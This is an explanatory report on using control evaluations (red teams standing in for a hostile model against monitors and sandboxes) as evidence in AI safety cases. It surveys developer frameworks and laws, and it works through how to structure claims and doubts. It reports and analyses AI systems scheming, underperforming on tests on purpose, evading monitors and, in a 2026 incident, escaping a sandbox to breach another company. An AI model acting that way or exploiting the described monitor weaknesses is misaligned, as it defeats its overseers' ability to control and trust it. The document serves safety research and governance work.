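# Control Evaluation Results as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

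## What control evaluations and safety cases are

A control evaluation is a test of the safeguards around an AI model. A red team of people or other models tries to defeat the safeguards by acting as a model that is trying to cause harm, and the testers record how often the safeguards fail to stop the harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades. Control evaluations are much newer; the work that AI researchers cite for the idea dates from 2023.

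A developer can use control evaluations in a safety case when it wants to deploy a model it cannot vouch for. Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and run code on its internal systems. The agent is skilled enough to plant a security hole or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, and nobody has shown that it would not do so. A model is called untrusted when, like this one, it is capable of serious harm and nobody has established that its intentions are good. The company can still argue that the deployment is safe because its safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them. This is called a control argument, and control evaluations supply much of the evidence for it.

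### How a control evaluation works

The safeguard designers, usually called the blue team, decide what the model may access, which of its actions need human approval, and who or what monitors it. The monitor is a person, model or program that reviews the AI system's actions and flags suspicious ones. The red team then takes the model's place and tries to cause a specified harm.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) adds a judge and has the red and blue teams compete over repeated rounds. The red team lists the safety properties that it thinks a hostile model could violate, then proposes an attack on the most important one and a set of tests that would reveal the violation. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the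 tests are a good way to detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If the proposal fails on any of these points, the red team must make a different one. Once the judge accepts a proposal, the red team runs the tests. If the safeguards hold, the red team moves on to its next proposal. If they fail, the blue team has to change them and a new round begins. The developer may deploy the model when the red team has no proposal left that the judge will accept. The red team can keep making proposals after deployment, and the judge can pause the deployment in response. Balesni and colleagues present this procedure as an outline and acknowledge that nobody has tried it extensively in practice.

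The main result is the failure rate, the share of red-team attempts that end in the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. The failure rate alone is not enough to judge the safeguards, because a monitor that flagged and blocked every action would bring it to zero but make the model useless. Testers therefore also run the safeguards on ordinary work and record the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions or tasks that the monitor flags. They also record how much reviewer time and computing the safeguards use, and how much they reduce the model's usefulness.

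In a hypothetical evaluation, a red team makes 200 attempts and 3 succeed, a failure rate of 1.5%. The monitor also flags 200 of 10,000 harmless tasks, a false alarm rate of 2%. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, those false alarms take about 33 hours to review. A more sensitive monitor might have caught two of the three successful attacks, but if it also doubled the false alarms, reviewing them would take 67 hours, and a company that finds this too much will be tempted to lower the sensitivity again after the test. The 1.5% is conditional on an attempt, so it doesn't estimate how often the deployed model will cause harm, since a well-meaning model would make no attempts.

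Control evaluations assume bad intent because it is hard to measure. The obvious test is a honeypot, a staged situation in which a model with bad aims would have a strong incentive to act on them. Balesni and colleagues give several reasons why good behaviour in honeypots is weaker evidence than it seems. The model may recognise that the situation is staged. It may believe the opportunity is real but judge it not worth the risk of getting caught. Or it may act on good opportunities only rarely, say once in 10,000. At that rate, a model would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 honeypots without acting badly (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), yet would act badly about 100 times over a million comparable opportunities in deployment.

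A control evaluation avoids this problem because the red team supplies the bad intent. The result applies whether the model is loyal or hostile. This assumes that the red team attacks at least as well as the model could, which is a large assumption.

### Safety cases, from reactors to software

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, such as keeping risk below a stated threshold; arguments that the system meets the objective; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Showing that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough, because the developer also has to explain why the system is therefore safe enough.

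The practice grew out of British industrial regulation, largely in response to accidents. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, also in the nuclear industry. Operators of British nuclear sites still hold their licences under an Act of that year. Condition 23 of the licence requires them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

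*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a seminar paper by an Australian offshore safety official, describes how safety cases spread to other industries. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Europe responded to the 1976 disaster at Seveso, Italy, with a directive under which Britain began requiring manufacturers in 1984 to write safety reports on their major hazards. The Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men on a North Sea oil platform in 1988, and Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases for the offshore industry, which had not used them before. Railways adopted them in the 1990s, and defence, aerospace, car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since done the same.

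These regimes prefer setting goals to prescribing methods. Wilkinson contrasts two old British rules. A 1965 rule forbade the use of a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A 1961 rule required only that dangerous parts of machinery be "securely fenced" and let the employer decide how. A safety case regime takes the 1961 approach much further. The operator identifies the hazards, chooses the controls and defends both before an independent regulator that can stop the activity. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case. While writing its own, one platform operator noticed that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million on modifications. That is an anecdote from a man who spent his career in such regimes, and Buhl and colleagues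 acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

At least one safety case has failed notoriously. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, describes the aircraft's safety case, which took the manufacturers four years to complete. It left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". People who write such cases set out to show that the equipment is safe, when they should look for reasons why it might not be. He still calls safety cases invaluable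 when people use them properly.

A control evaluation partly answers the Nimrod complaint because it includes a red team that succeeds only by proving the claim wrong. This works only if the red team wants to succeed. Balesni and colleagues worry that it may not, because every flaw it finds may delay a launch, and they suggest tying part of the team's pay to the flaws it uncovers.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

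Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram so that reviewers can see which statements support which others. One widely used notation is goal structuring notation, which was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Another is claims, arguments and evidence, named after its three elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

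Buhl and colleagues give a small example for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. In simplified form it runs as follows:

- Claim: the model does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment. Unacceptable means a probability of one in ten million per year, or more, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- Argument: to cause such an event the model would need certain dangerous capabilities. Experts have drawn a red line for each of these, and the model crosses none of them.
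- Evidence: the report of the expert consultation, the results of the capability tests, a report by external red-teamers, and a forecast of how far better prompts and tools could improve the model after release.

The safety case's scope allows for one year's expected progress in prompting and tools and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

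The middle line is the easiest to skip, but it needs the most checking. A low score on a capability test is evidence about catastrophe only if the experts thought of every relevant capability and the testers brought out the model's full ability, and a reviewer can dispute both. Feakins and colleagues fault one published AI safety case for resting a claim about cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The example also shows how far the evidence can be from the main claim. No set of capability tests could directly confirm a figure of one in ten million, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would suffice for a real system. A bigger diagram does not close this gap. Haddon-Cave has seen safety diagrams that were yards long, and he warns that people take false comfort in complexity.

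In a control argument, the evidence would be a failure rate from a control evaluation, and the argument would have to include reasons to expect that the model would not succeed if a red team did not.

AI developers rely on test results more heavily than reactor builders do. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional engineers design to a precise specification and can work out in advance how the parts may fail. AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it, and when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may update it without notice. Evidence about such a system comes mostly from observing its behavior, and that evidence can quickly go out of date.

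### Unable, contained or trusted

A developer can argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe because it is unable to, because the safeguards would stop it, or because it can be trusted not to try. Balesni and colleagues relate these arguments to one another with a product of probabilities. Their subject is scheming, by which they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend:

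P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

The developer needs to show that at least one factor is very small. An inability argument claims either that the model cannot reason well enough to scheme, which lowers P(can scheme), or that it lacks the skill to do serious damage even without safeguards, which lowers P(harm, if it schemes). A control argument also concerns P(harm, if it schemes), but with the safeguards in place. Arguments from trust, which the literature calls alignment arguments, concern P(will scheme, if it can). Balesni and colleagues intend the formula as an aid to reasoning and expect that any numbers people put into it today would be badly calibrated.

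In 2024, developers relied mainly on the argument that their models were unable to cause serious harm. This argument is convenient because it does not depend on safeguards, but it weakens as models manage more complex tasks and fewer harms are clearly beyond their abilities. A capable enough model might also underperform on purpose in tests, so a low score would no longer be good evidence of inability.

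Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, the safety case has to rely on trust or on safeguards. Balesni and colleagues do not think trust is a sufficient basis yet. Honeypots have the weaknesses described above, and researchers would have to establish which features of training produce scheming before a developer could show that its training process lacks them. Balesni and colleagues therefore use alignment arguments only as support, so the safety case depends mainly on safeguards.

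The formula shows why a developer can assume the worst about the model's intentions and still bound the risk. The developer sets P(can scheme) to 1, because the model is clearly capable enough, and P(will scheme, if it can) to 1, because nobody knows whether it will. The probability of harm from scheming is then at most P(harm, if it schemes), so if the safeguards keep that factor to 1%, the bound is 1%. If reviewers later accept evidence that the chance of scheming is at most one in ten, the bound drops to 0.1%. Testers cannot simply use their measured failure rate as P(harm, if it schemes), though, because the failure rate covers a single attempt and this factor covers everything a scheming model might try over its lifetime.

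In 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI safety research group Redwood Research sketched a control safety case whose central evidence was a red-team result.

Balesni and colleagues describe control arguments as inability arguments that take the safeguards into account, meaning that the model cannot cause the harm in the setting where it is deployed. The argument no longer holds outside that setting. If a thief copies the weights, the stolen model runs without a monitor, whereas a model that was incapable of the harm would remain so, at least until someone trained it further. They therefore count protection against theft among the assumptions of any control argument. They also know of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is better at subverting safeguards than the model it stands in for, and doubt that this would be true if the model were sufficiently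 capable.

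## What developers' frameworks and the law ask to be shown

A control evaluation can serve as evidence in a safety case only if the developer writes one, whether on request or by choice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that describes when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards and who must approve the next step. The companies can change these frameworks themselves. Laws in Europe and the United States now add binding duties, but they leave most of the choice of evidence to the developer.

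### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally because, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

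One of the industry recommendations concerns misaligned models and applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Once such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, its developer "should make a strong argument" that it will not. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

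At first the argument may be simple and rely mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of support:

- internal barriers, restrictions and code review that leave the model few opportunities for sabotage;
- capability assessments showing that the model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices;
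- monitoring or restriction of how models behave and how staff use them inside the company;
- evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

The list allows arguments from inability, control and trust, but it includes no test of the controls. Anthropic names monitoring as a safeguard without asking for a failure rate or a red-team attempt to get past the monitor. A developer could describe its monitor in detail and claim to have followed the recommendation. The strength of that argument would depend on the reader, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely about what good risk assessment is. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

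Anthropic recommends a higher standard of evidence once models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or once AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. By then, models may produce much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so developers should examine whether the models have manipulated key evidence. The same concern would apply to a control evaluation in which models wrote the attacks or scored the results.

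For its own models, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, with its assessment of the catastrophic risk they pose and the evidence. The report has to describe the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. It covers publicly deployed models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on sabotage but does not guarantee that it will, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

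Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only if the report covers models past the research threshold and is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks for it.

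Anthropic must delay in two situations if it lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, and Anthropic will delay until its risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. Elsewhere it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

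An earlier version was stricter on this point. If a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how it had mitigated them (Anthropic, 2026). On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was increasingly hard to rule out, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now publishes reports more regularly, but there are fewer circumstances in which a weak case would require it to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the transparency but points out that it still relies largely on self-reporting. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments,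 though it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) requires a safety case for some deployments, depending on the capability level the model has reached. At a critical level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked levels are lower and concern significant but not severe harm.

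Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can discover and use details of its deployment, and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. From then on, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as letting the model build security infrastructure or automate AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

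In this area, Google DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of two critical levels, both of which concern AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A control argument could therefore be relevant well before the company had to write a safety case, because a model might be able to evade basic oversight without having reached either level.

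Google DeepMind says it will assess its safeguards through threat modelling and testing, such as automated evaluations and red teaming. It adds that tests might suggest that outsiders "or the model in question" are very unlikely to circumvent the safeguards. A control evaluation measures whether the model can do so, although the company does not use the term. It lists the effectiveness of safeguards as one of several factors an assessment could consider, along with the size of the deployment and what is known about the model's propensities. At the stealth level, it can also accept the risk solely because the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous, but Balesni and colleagues would use evidence about propensities only as support.

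If the argument fails, the model must not be deployed externally or put to high-risk internal use, but its development may continue. An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify, makes the decision. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants proportionate safeguards that balance safety with innovation. These terms give reviewers a lot of discretion, and frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the thin section on governance and the limited accountability to outsiders. The new version still improves on the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in which the misalignment levels were exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

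### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

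The advisory group works from two reports, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of the safeguards and how OpenAI verifies that they work. Results from a control evaluation would fit naturally in the Safeguards Report. The group would then have to judge whether the results were good enough, because the standard, "sufficiently minimized", sets no numerical threshold.

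OpenAI is replacing this framework. In July 2026 some of its agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs models, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the rewrite the following month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model acts and receives rewards for success) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The new version does not appear to have come out yet.

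OpenAI has published guidelines for safety cases about training. A model in reinforcement learning takes actions with tools, so it can cause harm before deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as it is for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

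The proposed safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI wants developers to red-team the sandbox and surrounding systems repeatedly, using saved versions of the model from the training run. This amounts to a control evaluation in which the model attacks its own containment. Using these versions removes some of the doubt about whether the red team resembles the model, but if the model held back, the containment would look stronger than it is. The stated purpose is to find and close gaps, not to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

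OpenAI's guidelines call for a monitor with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of the misaligned actions that occur. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* specifies that the monitor should catch known types of misbehaviour. Good results on those would be weak evidence of how well it catches attacks that nobody had thought of, so a red team would still have to invent new ones. OpenAI also wants developers to track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that block the run.

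The review procedure is the most demanding in any of the companies' documents. As 卜 describes it, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company prepares a plan to pause all related runs if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the argument. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that leaders responsible for a run should be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

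OpenAI is still implementing the guidelines and expects to revise them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the announcement, thezvi is unsure that even full implementation would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice. A veto is valuable only if its holders are willing to stop a run their own company wants, and all the reviewers 卜 lists work for OpenAI.

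By November, OpenAI was describing safety reviews at every stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. At each review, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when it knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It gives alignment more weight as the model gains access.

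According to the November account, OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. It also evaluates monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has also replayed the Hugging Face incident to its new monitors. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, which does not commit the group to reviewing every one.

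InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed similar rules for the whole industry. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

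### The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's answer to it

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to set criteria in advance for whether a systemic risk is acceptable, to include a safety margin, and to proceed only if the risk meets the criteria. Loss of control is among the risks they have to assess.

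Each company fills in these criteria for itself. OpenAI did so in a document that it announced on 28 May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts the loss-of-control risk into three tiers according to what a model can do:

- At tier 1, a model completes complex tasks reliably but deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
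- At tier 2, it has roughly the impact of a human expert and can reliably evade detection by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- At tier 3, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of AI self-improvement. The tiers help to locate the point at which an inability argument stops working, but they limit control arguments too. At tier 2, reading the model's reasoning is no longer enough on its own. The definition of tier 3 rules out a safety case that depends on the monitor, so the developer would need containment that works without one, or evidence that the model is trustworthy.

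OpenAI applies its safety margins mostly to capability. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability) as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. A control evaluation needs a similar margin for the strength of the attack. If a developer would accept a failure rate of 2% per attempt, the 1.5% in the earlier hypothetical evaluation is below that limit but leaves little room for a model that attacks better than the red team did.

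If the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. That record is close to a safety case with a stated scope. The company promises to evaluate how effective its safeguards are, but it does not name control evaluations or safety cases in its provisions on risk assessment and mitigation.

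### California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

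The law requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, which is the situation control evaluations were designed for. A company cannot exclude a coding agent that runs on its own servers just because no customer uses it. OpenAI accordingly extends its Frontier Governance Framework to some internal uses. The law does not prescribe a test, so a developer may address this requirement with a control evaluation, an inability argument or something weaker.

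California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. If a framework says the company will red-team its monitor before internal deployment, skipping the test may be a violation. There is little to enforce if the framework says only that the company may consider red teaming. Companies can also choose which document is legally binding. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

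Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement, but how much an audit supports a control argument depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. Such a review could confirm that a company published its report on time without assessing how capable its red team was.

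### The documents compared

| Document | What the developer has to show | Evidence named | Who decides | If it is not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary) | The state of its models, safeguards and overall risk; a strong argument against sabotage is only a recommendation | Capability assessments, restrictions, monitoring, evidence about propensities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and trust | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise a matter of judgement |
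| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (voluntary) | Acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Red teaming, automated evaluations, threat modelling, evidence about propensities | An unnamed "governance function" | No external or high-risk internal deployment; development may continue |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (voluntary, under revision) | Sufficiently minimised risk before deployment, and during development at the Critical threshold | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | No deployment |
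| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines (voluntary, still being put into practice) | A safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run | Red teaming of containment, high-recall monitoring, tracking of evaluation awareness, a dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Any one of them can stop the run |
| OpenAI, November 2026 account (voluntary) | Sufficient combined protections at each stage | Red teaming of containment, tests of monitorability | A safety review, which the advisory group may examine | The model does not advance |
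| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (written to meet legal duties) | Acceptable risk with a safety margin and a written justification | Capability evaluations, expert red teaming, assessment of safeguards | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | No deployment without further safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under a binding Act) | Acceptable systemic risk under criteria set in advance, with a safety margin | Model evaluations and a written justification | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | The developer should not proceed |
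| California SB 53 (binding) | A published framework that covers models circumventing oversight during internal use | Left to the developer | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Civil penalty for failing to publish or follow the framework |

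## Stating the claim and dividing it into parts

The frameworks and laws mostly leave the developer to word the safety claim, and the wording determines what a control evaluation has to show. In an invented example, an AI company wants to give its staff an untrusted coding agent for 90 days, at 10,000 tasks a day, or 900,000 tasks in all. The company is worried about the loss of confidential data, and it will go ahead only if the probability of such a loss over the 90 days is below its acceptance level of 0.1%.

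### The top claim

The company has to say which model its claim covers, who may use it and with what permissions, which harm the claim rules out, and for how long. "The coding agent is safe" is too vague for any test result to confirm or refute.

The model needs a version number and a list of its tools and instructions. The company might allow changes to the agent's menus, but further training or access to another database would require a new safety case.

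The claim should specify conditions on users and permissions that the company can enforce. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, found that AI safety cases most often make conditional claims of this kind. One of their sample claims limits a system to text inputs from internal sources and to use by authorised employees. Such a claim no longer applies if a contractor borrows an employee's account.

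The company uses "loss" to mean a leak, in which confidential data reach someone outside the company without permission. The word could also mean that the agent deletes data, but deletion would need a separate claim, as would sabotage of the company's code.

The period also needs some thought. On day 80 the agent could write a security flaw through which data leak on day 120, a month after the deployment has ended. The company decides to count such leaks, because the agent caused them during the 90 days. Its claim then reads:

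> If staff use this version of the agent for 90 days, for up to 10,000 tasks a day, with the listed permissions and the tested safeguards, there is less than a 0.1% chance that anything it does in that time will cause confidential data to reach anyone outside the company without permission.

A reviewer can check every phrase in that sentence. It does not mention the agent's intentions, because a control argument assumes the worst about them.

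The company could have made the claim easier to support by comparing the agent with something familiar, such as by saying it is no riskier than last year's agent. Lee and colleagues found many claims of this type and complain that they often leave out whether anyone ever showed the older system to be safe. The company could also have made a broader claim, such as that the agent is safe for any customer and any task. Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody can assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose system one by one, and suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write cases for specific applications instead.

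### From the test results to the claim

The company now runs its control evaluation. A red team works from 20 scenarios and makes 300 attempts to leak data under each of two monitor settings. Three attempts succeed under the lenient setting, a failure rate of 1%, and none succeed under the strict setting.

These results describe what a red team managed in a test, one attempt at a time, whereas the top claim is about what the agent will do in 90 days of real work. Six further claims have to connect the two:

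- The company has identified the ways in which the agent could leak confidential data.
- The red team was at least as good as the deployed agent at getting data past the safeguards.
- The test resembled the deployment in every respect that affects whether an attempt succeeds.
- The failure rate is low enough to keep the risk over the 90 days below 0.1%.
- When the monitor raises an alarm, someone acts on it in time to prevent the loss.
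- The safeguards stay as the red team tested them for all 90 days.

The argument needs all six claims. Excellent statistics cannot make up for a weak red team, and a strong red team's results prove little if someone later switches the monitor off. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to check whether the smaller claims together imply the larger one, and whether the evidence adequately supports each smaller claim.

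Some of the six are simplifications, because no red team behaves exactly like an AI agent and no test fully matches deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers search their safety cases for such simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. For the coding agent, a small difference between test and deployment might not matter if the acceptance level is 10%, but might invalidate the argument if it is 0.1%.

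Balesni and colleagues divide a similar claim in much the same way. In their worked example, an AI company uses an agent internally to prepare training data for other models, and the top claim is that the agent poses no unacceptable risk within its one-year lifetime. They split this claim by type of threat and examine one threat, that the agent tampers with the data. The company claims that its safeguards would probably catch any attempt, and that it would then shut the agent down at once and investigate everything the agent had produced. The argument also depends on an easily overlooked claim that the agent's capabilities will not increase significantly during the deployment. For the coding agent, this means that the red team must still be at least as capable as the agent on day 90.

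### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in the safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a safety case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack:

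- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false. A log might show that the agent sent customer records to an outside address during a trial.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. The program that scored the red team's attempts might have recorded two leaks as harmless.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the claim follows from it. The strict setting may really have stopped all 300 attempts, but by a red team much weaker than the agent.

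Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss, because every number in the safety case may be correct. Balesni and colleagues' worked example contains one, because it assumes that the overall risk is acceptable if each separate risk is. But ten independent risks of 0.1% each add up to almost 1%. The company with the coding agent would make the same mistake if it wrote separate cases for leaks, deletion and sabotage and allowed each the full 0.1%.

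*Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, to the hazards of a physical system because engineers have to search for both. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the Nimrod crash as an example of the confirmation bias that can set in when they don't. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends including defeaters in the safety case diagram. Engineers then add new claims and evidence as they address each one.

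*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has either refuted each potential defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt. This is a demanding standard for a control argument, because nobody yet knows how to refute some of the defeaters. The company has to decide whether to accept those doubts, and the people who approve the deployment should see that it made this choice.

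### Evidence for each claim

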